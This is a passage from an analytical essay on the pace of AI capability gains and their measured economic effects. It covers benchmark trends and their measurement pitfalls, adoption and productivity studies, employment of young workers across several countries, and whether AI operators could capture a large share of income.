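Real work may be even harder for AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison shows that a week-long horizon is no guide to whether a firm can hand over a week of an employee's work. METR may still have measured its own tasks accurately, because the companies' tasks are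 messier.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of how long the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

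### The nearest thing to a jump

The Epoch index combines scores from dozens of tests. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year for ordinary language models and by 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024.

The changeover itself was quick. The best score went from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. At the earlier rate of 6 points a year, that rise would have taken about two years. But OpenAI's lead was short. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scored within three points of o1, and by the end of March Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had overtaken o1.

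From then until the summer of 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months' progress at the new rate. During the earlier, slower period, GPT-4 held first place for almost a year, from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed it.

Progress may have sped up again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal information from the company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment's main estimate, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. A doubled rate is a large change, but it is far slower than making several years' progress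 in a few months.

### Tests that went from failure to success in months

Scores on some individual tests have risen much faster. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out what to do in unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released the same month, scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, so two rival companies made large gains at about the same time.

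AI has also caught up in forecasting. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published by the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 20 points a question in spring 2025, but by only 0.26 on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. Forecasting takes judgement, so AI's recent gains go beyond code and mathematics.

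We can't tell from either pair of figures whether the improvement was smooth. A rise from 1 to 70 per cent in eight months could be about nine points a month or a single jump in October. New tests are also likely to show rapid gains, because their designers look for things that current models can't do, and a test on which models were already improving slowly would attract less interest. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores were 30 points apart only because the setup differed.

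The record is also uneven. In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart described a complex board game that AI systems struggled to get better at through repeated attempts.

### How a measure can create or hide a jump

AI progress can look steady or explosive depending on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that METR's time horizon doubles with about every six-percentage-point rise in the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. If three successive models complete 60, 66 and 72 per cent of the tasks, their scores rise in equal steps, but their horizons might go from 4 hours to 8 to 16. If we measured ability in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (from 293 minutes to 719) would be larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes this as a sign that hours are the wrong unit for ability.

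Apparent jumps can remain even on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Without that assumption, they found that difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model crossing the flat region would seem to leap ahead after a modest improvement. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

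Changing the mix of tests can also change the slope of a trend. Epoch AI finds that its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizons began growing 40 per cent faster that October. Lewis suggests that the two findings may share a flaw, so they may not be independent evidence of a speed-up. Many of the tests added from 2024 onwards involve coding, mathematics and reasoning in several steps, which the new models were good at. These tests also separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply, so the same gain in ability produces a larger gain in score. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short tasks to longer ones, close to where its trend steepens.

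Lewis admits the evidence for this is far from conclusive. But Epoch AI itself found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check. The late-2024 jump on the index could therefore be smaller than it looks, or limited to the subjects that the newer tests cover.

Averages can have the opposite effect and hide jumps. Suppose AI goes from always failing to always succeeding at each office task in a single day, and those days are spread evenly over ten years. Average success would rise by ten percentage points a year, which is close to what Mertens and colleagues found. The average would rise smoothly even though workers would see AI master each task overnight.

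Their data can't exclude this, because they used at most two examples of each task and had five models answer each one, so they could not follow a single task through successive generations of models. METR does run the same tasks repeatedly, and its results partly fit the abrupt pattern. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The MIT study is good evidence against most office work becoming automatable in one year, but weak evidence about how suddenly a particular job might become automatable.

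### Twenty steps in a row

Smooth gains can also have an abrupt effect when a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability r, the whole job succeeds with probability r^n.

| Reliability per step | 20-step job succeeds | 200-step job succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% |

Each step becomes only five percentage points more reliable from top to bottom, but the 20-step job goes from usually failing to almost always succeeding.

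The effect on an employer's costs can be sharper still. Suppose a worker does the 20-step job for $100, an AI attempt costs $5, checking the result costs $30, and an unnoticed failure costs $500. If the AI is 95 per cent reliable per step, the firm has to check every job and have a worker redo 64 per cent of them, for an average cost of $99, so it has almost no reason to switch. At 99 per cent, the average falls to $53. At 99.9 per cent, it is cheaper to stop checking and accept the occasional failure, and the average falls to $15. The prices are invented, but the example shows how a firm could go from ignoring a system to dismissing the people who check its work, without any jump in the system's ability.

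This holds only if any error ruins the job and errors are independent. Programmers and AI systems can often catch errors by running tests after every change. If checks find and correct four errors out of five, 95 per cent reliability at each step becomes 99 per cent. The 20-step job then succeeds 82 per cent of the time at the start, and 96 and then 99.6 per cent as the model improves, so the abrupt change mostly disappears. Errors are much harder to catch when the work requires judgement, or when a step can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account.

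Errors may also cluster, because a model that misunderstands the assignment gets most steps wrong, while one that understands it may get them all right. In the extreme case, the whole job succeeds as often as a single step, so raising the success rate per step from 95 to 99.9 per cent raises the job's success rate by only the same 4.9 points. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks suggest some clustering, since it failed the same tasks every time.

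The MIT data don't fit a simple model in which a task succeeds only if every step does, either. If a 100-minute task had ten times as many steps as a 10-minute one, success would fall from 68 per cent to about 2 per cent (0.68¹⁰), but the fitted curve gives 62 per cent. Many long office tasks may tolerate small mistakes, or the study's use of short written answers may have removed most of the steps.

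Where jobs do involve long chains of steps, a small lead in ability can become a large commercial lead. An operator whose system is 99.9 per cent reliable per step would complete 82 per cent of 200-step jobs, while a rival at 99 per cent would complete 13 per cent and have little to sell. If customers could catch four out of five errors, the completion rates would rise to 96 and 67 per cent, and the rival could compete on price.

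## What the use of AI at work shows so far

An AI system that does well on tests affects the economy only if employers use it and, as a result, produce more or need fewer workers. By late 2025, about two in five American workers were using generative AI in their jobs. By mid-2026, its effects on output were modest, and its effect on total employment was too small to detect.

### How many firms use AI, and for what

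Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Between 17 and 20 per cent said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives just over 21 per cent for the second quarter. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which breaks the Census figures down by firm size up to 9 August, shows that about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

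Firms have become good at predicting their own use of AI. At the end of 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using it within six months, which is close to the share that did. In the spring of 2026, 20 to 23 per cent expected to be using it six months later, so firms were not expecting a surge, though they could not have planned for a system that nobody had announced.

Longer trends are harder to measure because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements would count now but not before. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption, as measured by the old question, grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025. It also reports that about 41 per cent of individuals used generative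 AI for work in November 2025, when only about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI.

The two figures are compatible because large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to adopt AI, and because some employees use AI even though their employer has not adopted it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyses extra questions in the Census survey from November 2025 to January 2026, also finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI, and that those firms employed 32 per cent of workers.

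Most firms that used AI gave it a limited role. Of these firms, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 per cent used it only to help people with tasks they still did themselves. So at most about 6 per cent of all firms had let AI take over any task. Only 2 per cent reported that AI had reduced employment. Firms that used AI in more functions and spent more on it were more likely to have cut jobs. After accounting for both factors, the researchers found no clear link between employees' use of AI in their own tasks and job cuts.

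Anthropic's Economic Index sorts requests to the company's own Claude models by job task and by whether Claude does the task for the user (automation) or works on it with them (augmentation). In the index's September 2025 report, automation made up 77 per cent of business use through Anthropic's programming interface and about half of use in the Claude app. The higher figure for the interface is unsurprising, because it connects Claude to other software, often with nobody there to discuss the work.

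Even an automated request may be only a small part of a process. If a paralegal asks Claude to summarise a contract, then corrects the summary and advises the client, the index can record this as automation even though the law firm has handed over only one of several steps. The index also covers only Anthropic's customers.

Genre and Parpais report from a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. The figure leaves out the smallest firms, which use AI least in the American data, so it doesn't show that France is ahead of the United States. French firms had seen only limited productivity gains so far, but expected larger ones within three years, along with a moderate fall in employment.

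### A company that doubled its code changes

AI has had the most time to affect output in programming. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company has accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

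The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also got larger, and a higher share were new features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

To find out how much of the doubling came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same month. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first and kept rising with use, to about 1.46 times the original level by April 2026. The rest of the increase came for all developers at about the same time. It might also have come from AI, for example through automated code review, so in total AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

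Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, with weak statistical support. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The study is also a rough test of whether better models bring sudden gains, because it spans the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which many programmers regarded as large advances. After each release, developers who used AI did not clearly pull further ahead of those working without it. But the study could have missed a sizeable effect, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after Opus 4.6, and a better model could have helped both groups at once through shared tools.

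Reviewing the extra code became a problem. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less and approved more changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure would miss defects that take longer to surface.

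He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the industry. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, too little to distinguish from chance.

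### From code to software that people use

Turning a pull request into a finished product takes further work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several stages of this process for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI use was less common. The table shows developers' output after they adopted each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

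| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The two studies' results are compatible. Demirer and colleagues find an even larger increase in pull requests, which come in the middle of the chain, than He and colleagues do. Most of that increase had disappeared by the time software was ready for release. He and colleagues did not measure releases, so although the company's pull requests doubled, its customers may have seen a much smaller improvement.

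Some of the drop in the table is probably not a real loss, since AI can write longer code than a person would. The later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, is more informative. Before a release, people still have to check changes, make them work together and decide what is worth shipping.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the same idea of weak links that Jones and Tonetti apply to the whole economy. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and human effort at the next is only 0.25. If 1 per cent more code initially yields 0.5 per cent more finished changes, and reviewers work no harder, this elasticity implies that doubling the code raises the number of finished changes by 21 per cent. Unlimited code would raise it by 26 per cent.

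In the same model, AI loses less of its effect when it enters closer to the final product, because fewer human stages follow. A tool that helps with releases, for example, has fewer human stages after it than one that helps with typing. Firms are already moving AI into later stages, as the automated review at He and colleagues' company shows. The 30 per cent gain in releases therefore reflects which stages still needed people in 2025, when most of the developers in the study adopted agents. The gain could rise quickly if AI became good enough to test and release software without supervision.

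More software is also of little value if nobody uses it. Demirer and colleagues tracked new applications in four online marketplaces. From mid-2025 the number rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose less in Google Play, and changed little at SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, and a firm replacing its office staff would probably put much of its effort into such software.

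### Executives and national productivity

Executives are better placed than programmers to see whether faster work improves a firm's results. Yotzov and co-authors surveyed more than 5,000 executives for a 2026 working paper. Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce*, reports that eight in ten said AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their organisation. Executives might miss a productivity gain of 1 or 2 per cent, particularly if staff used the time saved to work less hard, but they would be much more likely to notice a system that had replaced a tenth of their workforce.

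National productivity figures are too coarse to reveal even large gains in one industry. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. If the 30 per cent rise in releases applied to all software, and the extra software were as valuable as the rest, the economy would be about 0.6 per cent larger. Spread over the three or four years in which programmers adopted these tools, that gain would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation in productivity growth, but the effect of replacing half of all office workers in a year would be visible.

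### The gap for young American workers

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs comes from American payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could help with or take over the work.

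They find no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups. The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

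Some of this gap may have arisen because young people took jobs in less exposed occupations instead, so it doesn't show that AI put a fifth of them out of work. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead. Employment is then 90 and 110, a gap of 18 per cent, with nobody unemployed. Such shifts probably don't explain the whole gap, because total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 per cent while employment in every older age group rose.

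The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more young workers leaving their jobs. That fits Drago and Laine's expectation that firms will stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

Several details suggest that AI is the cause, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. The declines are concentrated in occupations where, according to the Anthropic index, people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms.

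Other details suggest that AI is not the cause. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had begun to diverge in some respects before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when the researchers adjust for education, but this may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI may be best at the written knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reviewed the earlier version of the study and rejected the idea that its pattern was an early effect of AI.

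ADP's records may also exaggerate the gap, since the sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace most of the difference between ADP's records and the surveys to education, health care and public administration.

### Why other countries' results differ

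Hiring has fallen similarly in France, but employment has not clearly fallen. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that junior hiring in office jobs is down 28 per cent and that jobs people can do from home are easier to automate.

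Departures from permanent jobs have fallen too, which helps to explain how hiring could drop without a clear fall in staff numbers. Suppose a firm of 100 people used to lose ten a year and hire ten, and now loses six and hires six. It still employs 100 people but hires four fewer applicants a year. Hiring may also have fallen because people are staying in their jobs in a weak job market, leaving fewer vacancies to fill. In that case, AI would explain less of the fall in hiring.

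In a Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) report that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that were not. They could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics, in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), adds that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Centre for the Study of Living Standards' *The Weakest Link* attributes part of young Canadians' difficulties to a slowing economy.

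Widespread use of AI doesn't reliably hurt young workers more than others either. In 2025, 35 per cent of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average. Yet researchers in Norway used three methods and found no evidence that AI had hit young workers especially hard, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

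Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. The American gap is in the number of people employed, while the French one is in new permanent contracts. Hiring should react before employment does, because a firm that loses a tenth of its staff each year and normally replaces them all would shrink by only 5 per cent in the first year if it halved its recruitment.

The studies also use different comparison groups. The American study compares young people in jobs more and less exposed to AI, which controls for anything that affects all young workers equally, such as a general slowdown. It doesn't control for other causes that affect exposed jobs in particular, such as technology firms having hired too many people during the pandemic. Comparing young and older workers in the same occupations helps with that problem, but companies that need to save money often cut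 junior hiring first, with or without AI.

The French finding on total employment comes from comparing firms that report intensive use of AI with other firms. Reported use is more direct evidence of what AI does to an employer than exposure, which only measures what AI might do. But firms may adopt AI because they are already growing, and that growth would hide any jobs AI removed. Firms that use AI may also take customers from firms that don't, so that jobs disappear at those competitors instead.

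In the Canadian comparison, hiring fell both in jobs where AI could do the work and in jobs where it could not, so something other than AI must have been holding it down. AI may still have deepened the fall in a few occupations. None of these comparisons can detect an effect that hits both groups equally. If AI reduced employment by 3 per cent in every occupation, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs would be zero.

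The French Treasury concludes that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption is still modest. The payroll, French and Canadian studies all find that total employment has not collapsed, but they disagree about whether AI has already made it harder for young people to get a first office job.

### What slow effects can establish

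These results are strong evidence that a sudden shift had not happened by mid-2026. An operator could not have replaced labour across much of the American economy while employment in the most exposed occupations was still growing and four in five executives saw no effect.

The value of these findings as evidence about the future depends on why the effects have been slow. If the main obstacle is that firms need time to reorganise, a much better model will meet the same obstacle. The doubling at the company He and colleagues studied took ten months, even with unlimited AI budgets and a clear order from its leaders, and most of the gain that the researchers could attribute to AI came with practice. If the main obstacle is instead that AI makes too many mistakes to work unsupervised, a better model could remove it for thousands of firms at once. In the earlier example of a 20-step job, an employer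 had almost no reason to switch at 95 per cent reliability per step and a strong one at 99 per cent. A survey taken just before AI reached the higher level would have found people using it as an aid and hardly any job losses, which is what the Census Bureau found.

Both obstacles are probably real. The larger gains in newer code suggest that old systems limit what firms gain from AI, and a new competitor built around AI would not have that problem. Most firms that let AI only assist their staff may be waiting for it to become more reliable, or may never have tried to reorganise, and the surveys don't separate the two.

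Workplace data also don't cover systems that developers have not released. A company could use such a system to speed up its own research for months while national employment stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption might keep people employed in research that AI could do entirely, so staff numbers at AI companies are also a poor measure of how much research AI can do. They ask the companies to publish more direct measures, such as the share of technical advances that AI produces and the split of research budgets between people and computing.

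If an operator began to replace workers on a large scale, outsiders would notice fairly soon, because the Census survey runs every two weeks and Brynjolfsson and colleagues plan to update their payroll figures every month. That would leave time to respond to a change that took ten years. But in Davidson's most extreme case, a company outgrows the world in nine months, and a delay of a few months would use up much of that time.

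## Who captures the income from AI

Even if AI took over most human work, its operator might keep only a small part of the savings. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

### How Nordhaus got 2.2 per cent

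A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can leave its price unchanged and keep the saving until rivals copy the method. Nordhaus estimated what fraction of the saving firms keep at first and how fast that fraction shrinks, using data on productivity, prices and profits in American business outside farming. If firms kept much of the saving, fast productivity growth should have raised profits noticeably, but profits hardly responded. He put the initial fraction at about 7 per cent and its rate of decline at about 20 per cent a year.

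A simple formula shows how the two figures combine. A saving of $1 a year for ever is worth 1/d today, where d is the discount rate, the rate at which later money counts for less. If the innovator's part starts at a fraction f and shrinks at a rate m, it is worth f/(d + m). The innovator's share of the total value is therefore

f × d / (d + m).

With f at 0.07, m at 0.20 and a discount rate of 9 per cent, the share is about 2.2 per cent.

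An AI operator could earn a great deal by keeping even a small share of what AI saves employers. Suppose AI saved them the full $50 trillion a year that Hadshar estimates the world pays for human work. An operator that kept 7 per cent would earn $3.5 trillion in the first year, far more than any company has ever earned, but only about 3 per cent of world output. If that income fell by a fifth each year, it would be below $400 billion after ten years.

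To capture most of the world's income, an operator would have to keep a much larger share of the saving for much longer. If it started with 80 per cent and lost only 2 per cent of that share a year, it would capture about 65 per cent of the total value under the formula.

AI could break the historical pattern for several reasons. A factory can take apart a machine it buys, but a business that rents a closed AI model never sees its parameters. Few companies can afford to train a competing model. The operator can also see what customers use the system for, which helps it charge each of them close to what the work is worth. In addition, Nordhaus's figure is an average over the whole economy, and some innovators with strong patents have done much better. On the other hand, rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers, and AI researchers change jobs often.

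### Two monopolies that lasted

Standard Oil controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining by around 1880. Its share had fallen to roughly two thirds by 1911, partly because new oil fields in Texas gave rivals such as Gulf and Texaco their own supplies. That year the Supreme Court ordered the company to split into 34 parts, more than four years after the government sued.

AT&T stayed dominant for longer. Its first monopoly rested on Alexander Graham Bell's patents and ended soon after they expired in 1893 and 1894, when thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market. AT&T then built a second monopoly by buying many of those companies. It lasted until competitors such as MCI began carrying long-distance calls by microwave and the government sued in 1974. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, more than nine years after the suit.

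Neither company came close to controlling the economy. AT&T's revenue in 1983 was about $70 billion, or 2 per cent of American output, and regulators had limited its prices for decades. Both companies were protected mostly by equipment that rivals couldn't cheaply duplicate, such as pipelines and telephone wires. In AI the closest equivalent is the data centre, so owning compute may matter more in the long run than having the best model at a given time.

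Nine years would be far too slow if an operator could gain control in two or three. Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that competition cases brought after the harm can't keep pace with technology markets. Governments have faster tools, such as the American restriction on foreign access to Fable 5, but they have mostly used them for security rather than to protect competition.

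### How long a lead lasts

Leads among the top AI companies have been brief. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard based on Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index since March 2023, so a company has held first place for three to four months on average.

The differences between the leading companies' models have also been small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424 points, so people would prefer Anthropic's answer to DeepSeek's about 61 per cent of the time. These votes probably understate the differences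 on difficult work, because most people can't tell which of two good answers to an expert question is better.

Open-weight models limit what even a group of leading companies can charge, because anyone with enough chips can run them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures their lag behind closed models as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI measures the lag in a similar way using its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

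| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, American models only (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models*) | 4–6 months |
| Private tests (*How far behind are open models*) | 8–10 months |

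The longer lag on private tests suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar questions than on new ones. If so, the shorter lags overstate how quickly customers could switch. The longest lag in the table is about as long as the nine-month lead in Davidson's calculation of how a company might outgrow the world.

A lag of a few months can still leave customers with a usable substitute. By Mozilla's figure, the best closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones. Mozilla finds that either kind is good enough for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view. It says that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in early 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the programming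 tasks that made Anthropic rich. By August, Fireworks, which runs such models for customers, was processing more text a day than OpenAI's API had in March.

This protection depends on companies continuing to publish their models. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers could stop publishing them, or China's government could make them stop. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The figures also cover only models that companies have released. If the leading company has been using a better system internally for six months, the real lag is six months longer.

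### Falling prices

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest price of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. That price has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

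The price of a given level of AI capability falls fastest at the start, by 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches that level and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. At the initial rate, a task that costs $100 when AI first manages it would cost $34 after three months and less than $12 after six. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. By comparison, the innovators Nordhaus studied lost their advantage at about 20 per cent a year.

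However, the price of a test score leaves out some of the costs of finished work. As one reader of the article pointed out, a business also pays for failed attempts, for software to check the results and for the person who approves them, and these costs probably fall much more slowly. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked whether investors were subsidising the low prices. If Anthropic is typical, subsidies can't explain much of the fall. Its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3 per cent of revenue, so a small price rise would have covered it.

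The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than people suppose, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to reach 75 per cent on a difficult science test. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Cheaper models help a leader keep its customers, but the customers get most of the savings.

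### What Anthropic earns

Falling prices have not stopped AI companies' revenue from growing, because customers use far more AI and move to better models. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from a document Anthropic filed in November before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52 per cent instead of 47.

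The United States produces about $8 trillion of goods and services a quarter, so Anthropic's quarterly revenue equals about 0.2 per cent of American output. This figure overstates Anthropic's share, because some of its customers are abroad and much of the revenue goes to its suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter.

At 47 per cent growth a quarter, revenue would reach today's American output after n quarters, where

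17 × 1.47ⁿ = 8,000.

Revenue would take 16 quarters, or four years, to match current American output. This is not a forecast, because the result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate. At the second quarter's growth rate of 144 per cent, it would take only seven quarters, but growth then fell by two thirds in a single quarter. If growth kept falling by two thirds each quarter, revenue would level off at about $21 billion and never come close. Even if growth fell by only a tenth each quarter, revenue would level off at just under $800 billion, a tenth of current American output.

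There are also physical limits. If Anthropic kept spending nearly 60 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue, it would need about $4.7 trillion of compute a quarter by the end of the four years. Its customers could pay it $8 trillion a quarter only if AI had made the economy much larger or if they had stopped buying almost everything else.

Anthropic doesn't yet keep much of its revenue as profit. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the loss mainly on compute rented at short notice, and its costs also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and share-based pay, its profit was 15 per cent of revenue, down from 19 per cent.

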